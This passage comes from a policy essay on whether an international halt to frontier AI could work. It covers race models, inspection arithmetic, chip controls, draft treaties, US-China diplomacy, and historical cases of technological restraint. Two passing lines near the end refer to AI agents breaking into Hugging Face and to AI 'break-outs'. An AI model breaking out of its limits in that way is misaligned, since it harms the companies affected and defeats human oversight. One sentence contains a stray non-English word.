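| Halt | 0.6 | 0 |
| Race, with *q* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Race, with *q* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 0.4 each, although each would get 0.6 if both halted. Once that chance exceeds 40%, a country that races alone gets less than 0.6, so each prefers to halt if the other does. But neither wants to halt alone, because it would then get nothing. Two governments that both fear catastrophe could therefore keep racing only because neither trusts the other to halt.

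Inspection can help even when the risk is only 20%. Suppose both countries agree to halt, and inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat. If they catch one, both countries go back to racing and get 0.4 each. Otherwise the cheat gets 0.8. Cheating stops paying when:

0.8 × (1 − *d*) + 0.4 × *d* < 0.6

This is true once *d* is more than one half, so inspectors do not have to catch every cheat. They can miss more if campaigners persuade governments that the danger is greater. If governments put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, inspectors would have to catch two cheats in three, but at 30% three in ten would be enough.

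The example leaves out a lot. It gives losing the race the same score as dying in a catastrophe, though most people would rather lose. If a catastrophe scored −1 instead of 0, each country would prefer a joint halt once *q* passed 0.2 rather than 0.4. Real governments also disagree about *q*, and each may believe that its own engineers are more careful than its rivals'. There are more than two competitors, and some are companies whose executives would gain personally from winning.

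The most serious omission is time, because a side that cheats and is caught late keeps a head start. If that lead gave it a 75% chance of winning the renewed race, being caught would be worth 0.6, the same as halting honestly, and cheating would be the better choice unless inspection were perfect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed model of AI companies that agree to slow down. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and the longer this delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds. Inspectors therefore have to look inside the laboratories, because it may be too late to react once a forbidden model is released.

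### "Racing to the Precipice"

In the two-country example, the chance of catastrophe is the same however hard the countries compete. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In their model, competition makes catastrophe more likely because teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

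The race is a game that the teams play once, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
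4. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, using the winner's level of safety.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With full enmity, their best level of safety is *μ*/*n* if they know nothing and *c*/*n* if each knows only its own capability. If they know everything, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up. In all three cases it cannot exceed 1. Putting *μ* = 2 into these formulas gives the following average chances of disaster:

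| Number of teams | They know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely because the leader's advantage tends to be smaller in a crowded race. But if teams barely mind a rival winning, an extra team can reduce the risk, because the best of a larger group is likely to be more capable and so has room to take more precautions.

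More surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities can make teams less safe. Suppose everyone knows that one team has a capability of 1.5 and the next has 1.2. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because if it took more care, the second team could win by cutting its own precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. Teams that don't know how close they are have less reason to reduce safety to match the gap. Real people may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who fell behind behaved less safely.

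The teams in the model cannot agree to stop or respond to what a rival does, so these results are not a strong argument against inspection, even though inspection gives rivals information. Countries that have agreed to a halt need to know whether the other side is keeping it, and they can learn this without learning how good the other side's best model is. A sensible inspectorate would report only forbidden training runs.

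### What inspectors would have to watch

Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Countries can make this material only in specialised plants, which are expensive and hard to hide for long. Finished warheads are much harder to find because they are small and their designs are secret, so treaties between Washington and Moscow relied heavily on counting the missiles and bombers that carry them.

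Carbon dioxide comes from millions of exhaust pipes, boilers and chimneys. Governments estimate most of these emissions from fuel sales instead of inspecting every source, since a tonne of a given coal releases a predictable amount when it burns. Some misreporting is also tolerable, because a country that hides 1% of its emissions contributes only about 1% more to warming than its reports imply.

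Frontier AI training is easier to locate than the sources of carbon dioxide emissions. Training a leading model takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, usually in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a more powerful one the next, so knowing where they are is not enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore examines three tasks: locating the chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are genuine.

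| | Nuclear weapons | Carbon emissions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors watch | Uranium, plutonium, missiles and bombers | Mainly fuel use | Chips, what they are computing, and research |
| Places to watch | Few enough to visit | Millions | Few large data centres, but many small groups of chips |
| Permitted activity that looks similar | Making reactor fuel | Not applicable, since all emissions count | Running existing models |
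| Possible result of missing one violator | A new nuclear-armed state | Slightly more warming | Superintelligence |

The last row shows the hardest problem for an AI treaty. Climate agreements can survive plenty of cheating and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived some, but campaigners who fear superintelligence believe a single secret project could kill everyone.

### A narrow supply chain

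Supporters of a halt put much of their hope in the AI chip supply chain, which depends on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the largest share of those. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of the fast memory the chips need. If the few governments involved cooperated, they could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre.

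The United States already uses this supply chain against China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That month the Commerce Department further restricted China's access, including to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

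These controls may weaken the supply chain as a tool for a future treaty. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to make its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators argue that more American restrictions will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. A treaty could cover Chinese factories as well, but inspectors would then depend much more on Beijing's cooperation.

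### Smuggled chips and published models

Chips also get past existing export rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI computers of that year, used 100,000. Smuggled chips end up with many different buyers, so they do not form a single computer of that size, but smuggling on this scale suggests that export rules alone could not enforce a strict halt.

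Some of the models a treaty might control are already public. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them, and no inspector can recall the copies. China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, several times the limit that MIRI proposes for new models. China also has a diplomatic interest in such releases. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI.

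Most proposals for a halt would not restrict published models. But these models make a halt easier to evade, because improving a good model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

### Cheaper training

Better algorithms are a bigger problem than smuggling. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The treaty they propose would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take fewer than 10^22 after a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it.

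Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven when researchers introduced it in 2017. Inspectors would have had little warning of the change. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, which was done before AI systems began to do much of the research themselves, so the rate may now be higher.

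If training keeps needing less computing power, inspectors will have to check ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that a lasting halt must restrict research as well as computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that some research would undermine inspections. Methods for training one model across many scattered sites, for example, would leave no single large data centre to inspect.

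### The proposed treaties

MIRI has published the most detailed plan for a halt, including a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and press other countries to join. Its main rules are:

- **Training:** nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and in PauseAI's proposal.
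- **Chips:** nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.
- **Research:** members ban work that would make general AI more capable or inspections harder. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars remain legal.
- **Enforcement:** members start with export controls and sanctions, and may go on to disrupt a project that is trying to build superintelligence.

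The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for many years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The plan's designers admit that it would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that neither government was worried enough to accept it, so they suggest that the two governments start by exchanging information and then add restrictions in stages.

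Other proposals would require less at first. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and set up an international commission to oversee the rules. The Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty would be easier to sign because its restrictions would begin only after a warning. But somebody has to recognise the warning in time, and Anthropic found it hard to tell when its own thresholds had been crossed.

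*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes an arrangement that needs much less trust. It argues that governments could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came close to dominance, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks. Governments would need good spies rather than inspectors in every data centre, but one that mistook an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one might start a war.

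### Could inspectors enforce a halt?

MIRI's draft would probably work well against large, conventional training runs. Hiding tens of thousands of chips, their electricity supply and their operators would be difficult for a company and risky for a government. Inspectors who caught most cheats quickly would often be good enough, going by the arithmetic of the two-country example.

Research is much harder to police, since testing an idea for a better algorithm may take only a few small experiments. MIRI's researchers think inspectors could still police it because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret groups. The United States has restricted nuclear research in similar ways, but AI researchers have published their methods for years, and scientists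 in many countries already know them.

This part of the plan has also become weaker since November 2025, because counting skilled people is less useful now that AI agents can do some of the work. MIRI's researchers had warned that a halt must come before AI can substantially automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The draft does not include controls on use, which would be more intrusive and would rule out the promise that people could keep their current chatbots.

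Another weakness is that the chips would still exist, so a country that left the treaty openly could start a forbidden training run almost at once, while the others debated sanctions. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a country by a decade or more, but it would also end most of the uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve. MIRI chose to keep the chips and rely on quick enforcement.

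Critics also fear that the system would help authoritarian governments, since officials would have new powers to watch computers and question scientists. MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the race to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny because a handful of people might control it. Their argument depends on believing that superintelligence is near, and a person who doubts that has little reason to accept the surveillance.

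Judging by the technical objections, a treaty could slow the most dangerous work for some years, though it would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited to sign it and the longer it lasted. The objections do not show that a halt is impossible.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked for a halt, but they have begun to talk about AI's dangers. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two countries had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to discuss AI's risks and benefits in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

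Xi Jinping says AI should remain under human control, but he also wants much more of it. According to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump at the September summit that their countries could continue talking and jointly prevent AI's misuse. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth", and urged them to use AI to upgrade their industries.

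Trump told the same meeting that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He then promised to oppose "globalist" attempts to regulate or stifle it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

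His officials have gone a little further in private talks than his speeches suggest. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is the nearest the two leaders have come to a shared limit on AI, but it covers only military use and would not slow the technology's development. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

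Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in a commentary that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments matched their policies to their stated aims. It cited the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to keep talking.

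In terms of the two-country example, both governments act as though they think the chance of catastrophe is small. Bessent's claim that China would not pause may be right, but it is untested because neither side has publicly offered the other a joint halt with inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and are expected to deal with tariffs.

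## What happened when people tried to stop other technologies?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that societies almost never keep a useful technology out for long. The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out most foreign technology for nearly 300 years, but both eventually gave in. If he is right, people who stay away from AI protests are being realistic.

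But most people who want to halt AI would welcome a 300-year delay. Governments and campaigners have also held back several modern technologies, some for decades.

### Three attempts to limit nuclear weapons

The most ambitious attempt failed within months. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the United States representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mining. Once the authority was working, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up. Baruch also wanted a guarantee that countries that broke the rules would be punished, with no great power able to veto the punishment. Atomic scientists had campaigned for international control, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had helped draft the plan that Baruch adapted.

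The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the bigger risk. That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission backed the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union was expected to veto it in the Security Council. The United States had exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks, and Stalin was already building his own bomb, which he tested in 1949.

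Sweden gave up a nuclear bomb it could probably have built. It pursued nuclear weapons from the 1940s and had the technical ability to build them by the late 1950s, when most Swedes and many leaders of the governing Social Democrats were in favour. Opinion then turned. Grassroots groups such as the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs campaigned against the programme, which threatened to split the governing party and competed with the welfare state for money. The military case also weakened, because a small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war instead of deterring one. The government formally abandoned the bomb in 1968. Sweden has kept to that decision, although it joined NATO in 2024 and so gained the protection of American nuclear weapons.

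The 1963 nuclear test ban, which followed years of protest over fallout, has also lasted, largely because it left underground tests legal. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since.

### Spray cans, crops and clones

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and by 1978 the United States had banned most CFC sprays. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first cut CFC production and later ended it.

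The powerful companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes instead. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a treaty when it saw that global rules would create a market for its substitutes. The United States would have gained even by acting alone. One estimate put the US cost at $21 billion and the US benefit, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $3.5 trillion. Every UN member has since joined the treaty. In the 2010s some factories in eastern China went back to making a banned CFC, but scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere and emissions fell again.

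The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is the best example of activists beating an industry without a disaster to cite. World sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto, a leading producer, was worth more than $25 billion. Over the same years, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people suspicious of scientists tampering with nature, though neither involved GM crops.

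Campaigners used that suspicion well. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and the British chain Iceland did so in March 1998. The other big chains followed within about a year. Activists also trampled test fields, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Several governments imposed national bans, and by 1999 the European Union had in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

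Approvals later resumed, but European farmers still grow only about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe also imports GM animal feed, so the campaign limited the planting of GM crops more than their use. It achieved this even though most scientists consider the approved crops safe.

Stopping human cloning hardly required a protest movement. When scientists announced Dolly's birth in February 1997, governments, churches and many biologists immediately objected to cloning people. President Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in January 1998. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby since. There was little to gain, because infertile couples could use in vitro fertilisation, and the method failed far too often to use on people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.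 The taboo has limits, however. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and he went to prison for it.

### Two cancelled experiments on the sky

Some scientists want to study whether spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Two of the best-known experiments ended before releasing anything. Campaigners opposed both, but their opposition probably contributed much more to ending one than the other.

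SPICE, a British university project, planned a test in which it would pump water up a hose held aloft by a balloon. Its managers postponed the test on 26 September 2011. The same day, the campaign organisation ETC Group published a letter opposing the test, which more than 50 groups eventually signed. The letter came too late to have caused the postponement, though the managers had expected opposition. The team cancelled the test the following spring, and its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application.

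Campaigners won a clearer victory against SCoPEx, a Harvard project. In 2021 the team planned a flight over northern Sweden to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard call off the flight. About a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

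The wider restraint may not last. In 2025 a British government agency funded new outdoor experiments, and a start-up called Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop the technology commercially.

### How large were the temptations?

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if the actor could have expected to gain substantial value and would not have directly suffered the feared harm. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what was at stake in each.

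| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | For COVID-19, $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for speed |

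Most of these enormous sums would not have gone to the people who could have pursued the technology. A company that cooled the planet, for example, could not have charged everyone who benefited. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, since the real incentive might have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies, by contrast, charge their customers directly.

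The cases show that disapproval can be powerful. AI Impacts notes that an oil executive who paid to spray particles into the stratosphere would sound like a villain, and that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators might not have survived. Scientists had the most influence early on. Few published on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI research is long past the stage when a professional taboo could keep the field small.

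Stopping people from using a technology can also slow its improvement. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so the industry had fewer chances to learn from building them. Restricting use might not slow AI in the same way, because a company can improve its models in private. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that the American government held back in June 2026 could still have helped their makers develop the next ones.

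### Charlie Harrison's estimates

None of this separates the effect of protest from other causes. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined AI protests, tried to do that in two studies in 2023. He rejected Suleyman's comparison with electricity and printing because lone inventors developed many such technologies without big companies or an arms race. He looked instead for technologies that had powerful commercial or military backers and whose opponents feared a catastrophe.

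Harrison's broader study estimates a range for how much protest changed the odds in each case. For example, if a treaty had a 50% chance with the protests and would have had a 40% chance without them, their influence was ten percentage points. Harrison originally subtracted the chance without protest from 100%, until a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
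|---|---|
| Britain's stronger emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards the nuclear freeze campaign's aims | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its Soviet weapons | 5–15 |
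| Sweden giving up its bomb | 1–15 |
| Stricter international ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures are Harrison's personal judgements, and he spent only a few hours on most of the cases. Historians also can't observe how the 1980s would have gone without the marches. The GM figure is better supported, since his other study took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians.

The table's ranking is more informative than its exact numbers. Harrison thinks protest made the most difference where a university or a single government could give way on its own, and much less difference to weapons and international agreements. An effective halt to AI would need an international agreement about something that armed forces want, so it belongs near the bottom of the table.

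The GM study is more encouraging for a small campaign. Harrison found no protests against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got attention by dressing as superheroes and occupying Monsanto's offices, and they could put pressure on many targets, including supermarkets and national governments. AI campaigners have fewer targets, because shoppers cannot easily avoid a technology built into so many products, and a country without a frontier AI company has very little development to ban.

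In 2023, Harrison thought the main obstacle to a pause was a shortage of political allies. Green parties had joined the governments of France and Germany by the time those countries turned against GM crops, whereas no party in power wanted to pause AI. That has changed only a little since Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, because they do not control the government.

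A reader of the broader study objected that none of the industries in it could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that no government had considered those technologies uniquely important to national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. Harrison replied that the stakes had been high for other industries too. He pointed to Germany's 2010 decision to keep reactors open longer, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. The government reversed it the next year, after the Fukushima accident. He also thought biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were in 2023. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year.

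The objection is stronger now than when the reader made it. Anthropic was worth about $5 billion in 2023 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, about 30 times Monsanto's value in the 1990s after adjusting for inflation. Leading the Future, one of the AI industry's political groups, spent more on the 2026 elections than the biotechnology companies spent on lobbying in an average year. Harrison's cases therefore show that campaigners can beat a rich industry, but they include no win against one as rich as AI.

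### What did the nuclear freeze achieve?

AI campaigners looking for a precedent for restraining a military technology usually cite the nuclear freeze campaign. Lovely recommends it because its demand was simple and applied to both superpowers. Lovely also argues that campaigners don't need to "reinvent the wheel" to stop AI, but following the freeze campaign's example is good advice only if that campaign worked.

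The nuclear freeze campaign failed to win the freeze it demanded. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) listed the American weapons that a freeze would stop, including the MX and Trident II missiles, the B-1 and Stealth bombers, and cruise missiles. The United States went on to build all of them.

The United States built fewer of some nuclear weapons than planned. In December 1982 Congress withheld money for producing the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the nuclear freeze campaign with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The House approved the missile the following May, but Congress later limited the number deployed to 50, half of what Reagan wanted.

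The larger claim is that the campaign pushed Reagan towards arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* says his administration at first rejected it. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, "maybe I should go see" the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests public pressure was on his mind. The historian Stephanie Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that peace activists brought forward Reagan's talks with the Soviet Union and influenced what both sides proposed.

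Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Reagan said "I'm with you" to the protesters in a radio address in April 1982, then accused people of manipulating the movement that October. Harrison reverses the order, saying that Reagan första called the protesters Soviet dupes and later told them "I'm with you". Reagan was evidently willing to flatter the campaign and attack it in the same year. He may also have needed less persuading than his critics supposed. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* says he set out to co-opt the freeze but sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In 1986 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish them.

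The columnist Charles Krauthammer thought the nuclear freeze would have made arms control harder. He called its supporters' concern laudable but the freeze itself a sentiment, not a plan. In a passage quoted in Partisan Review (1986), he wrote that the freeze sought real reductions but "removes any leverage we might have to bring them about". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* added that the Soviet Union was already ahead, so a freeze would have preserved its advantage.

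The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports Krauthammer's argument about leverage. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe in place and kept American missiles out. NATO deployed the American missiles instead, and under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union might never have agreed to this if the United States had not had missiles to give up in return.

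But the American missiles arrived in 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out in response. The agreement came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. He was much readier to make concessions than his predecessors, and that August he adopted one of the freeze's demands by unilaterally suspending Soviet nuclear tests, though Reagan did not do the same. Gorbachev's role means that neither American strength nor American protest fully explains the agreement.

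The freeze campaign probably made Reagan keener to be seen negotiating and reduced the number of MX missiles. It was a minor cause of the treaties, so Harrison's 5 to 15 points seem about right. Krauthammer, in *Reagan's critics fumbling to save face*, later dismissed the whole episode as "nuclear hysteria", which goes too far, because an unwise proposal can still frighten a government into doing something sensible. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026) argues that movements get no credit unless their organisers claim it, and the freeze's organisers had less to claim because they had asked for something else.

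Rothman applies Krauthammer's judgement to people seeking to freeze AI, whom he calls the "most dogmatic opponents" of the technology. But the nuclear freeze's leaders drew crowds partly because they were not dogmatic, and they cut demands that might lose votes. Critics of the nuclear freeze also objected that it would preserve an opponent's lead. The United States is ahead in AI, so a freeze at present levels would instead preserve an American advantage, and China would have more reason to complain.

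### How does AI compare?

Some of these efforts may have lasted because the technologies had substitutes, few producers, visible harms, and little military value.

| Case | Substitute | Few producers? | Visible harm? | Military value | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | None | Yes | Yes | Very high | It never began |
| Swedish bomb | Conventional forces | Yes | Yes, at Hiroshima | Disputed | Yes |
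| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Underground tests | Yes | Yes | Low, given the substitute | Yes |
| CFCs | Other chemicals | Yes | Yes, from 1985 | Low | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | Ordinary crops | Yes | No | None | Mostly |
| Human cloning | In vitro fertilisation | No | Only in animals | None | Yes, so far |
| Geoengineering experiments | Cutting emissions | Yes | No | Low | It is weakening |
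| Frontier AI | Existing models, in part | Yes, for now | Little | High | |

**Substitutes** were available in every case where the restraint lasted. AI partly meets this condition. Customers could manage with today's models and narrow systems, such as those that forecast hurricanes, but a government that fears a rival's superintelligence has no obvious substitute for having its own.

**Few producers** is the condition AI meets best, and supporters of a halt rely on it heavily, but it is a poor guide to whether a halt will succeed. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Many laboratories could have tried to clone a person, yet none is known to have succeeded. Having few producers makes a halt easier to enforce once they accept it, but doesn't ensure that they will agree to one.

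**Visible harm** helped produce the two treaties that worked, on atmospheric nuclear tests and CFCs. AI's harm is less visible, since its break-outs have so far hurt companies more than people. But Europeans turned against GM crops even though the crops had no victims, so campaigners may not have to wait for a disaster.

**Low military value** fits the record of which technologies were stopped at least as well as the availability of substitutes does, and AI's military value is high. American officials describe a lead in AI as a defence against China, and the Pentagon buys from most of the leading laboratories. Sweden is the most hopeful precedent, because its leaders changed their minds about whether a nuclear bomb would make them safer. Generals might likewise turn against superintelligence if they believed that nobody could control it.

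The campaign to halt AI therefore has one clear advantage, the least useful of the four, and one partial advantage. It also has less room for failure. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as worrying as one to a person who fears nuclear waste, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Matching the success of the campaign against GM crops would be far from enough, because American companies would remain free to continue.

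*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by a researcher who worked on AI Impacts' cases, argues that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it from spreading, because other countries can copy designs that already exist. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program before it had a bomb, while the Baruch Plan tried to control a weapon that had already destroyed two cities. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so a ban on it would still have the easier task of preventing an invention.

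### Famous cases are a biased sample

Seven cases chosen for their different outcomes cannot show how often restraint succeeds. People who hope to stop AI tend to cite the Montreal Protocol, while people who think stopping it is hopeless cite the printing press. Campaigns that failed quickly are easy to forget, and so are those that succeeded early, because a technology nobody developed looks in hindsight as though it would never have worked. A campaigner could also easily present a technology abandoned for other reasons as a victory for caution. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States considered using nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, but gave up the idea mainly because of cost and weak commercial prospects.

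Some apparent successes also turn out to be failures. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. A list of successful bans compiled in 1980 would probably have included that treaty.

A fairer test would list every technology that met organised opposition in a given decade and count how many went ahead anyway. Nobody seems to have done this. AI Impacts lists further candidates, including airships, nanotechnology and fracking, but it has not investigated them, and it chose them because somebody appeared to have held back. With so few cases and so many differences between them, almost any theory of why restraint works will fit. The comparison above also relies heavily on the failure of the Baruch Plan, a single case from a year when the two governments involved were becoming enemies.
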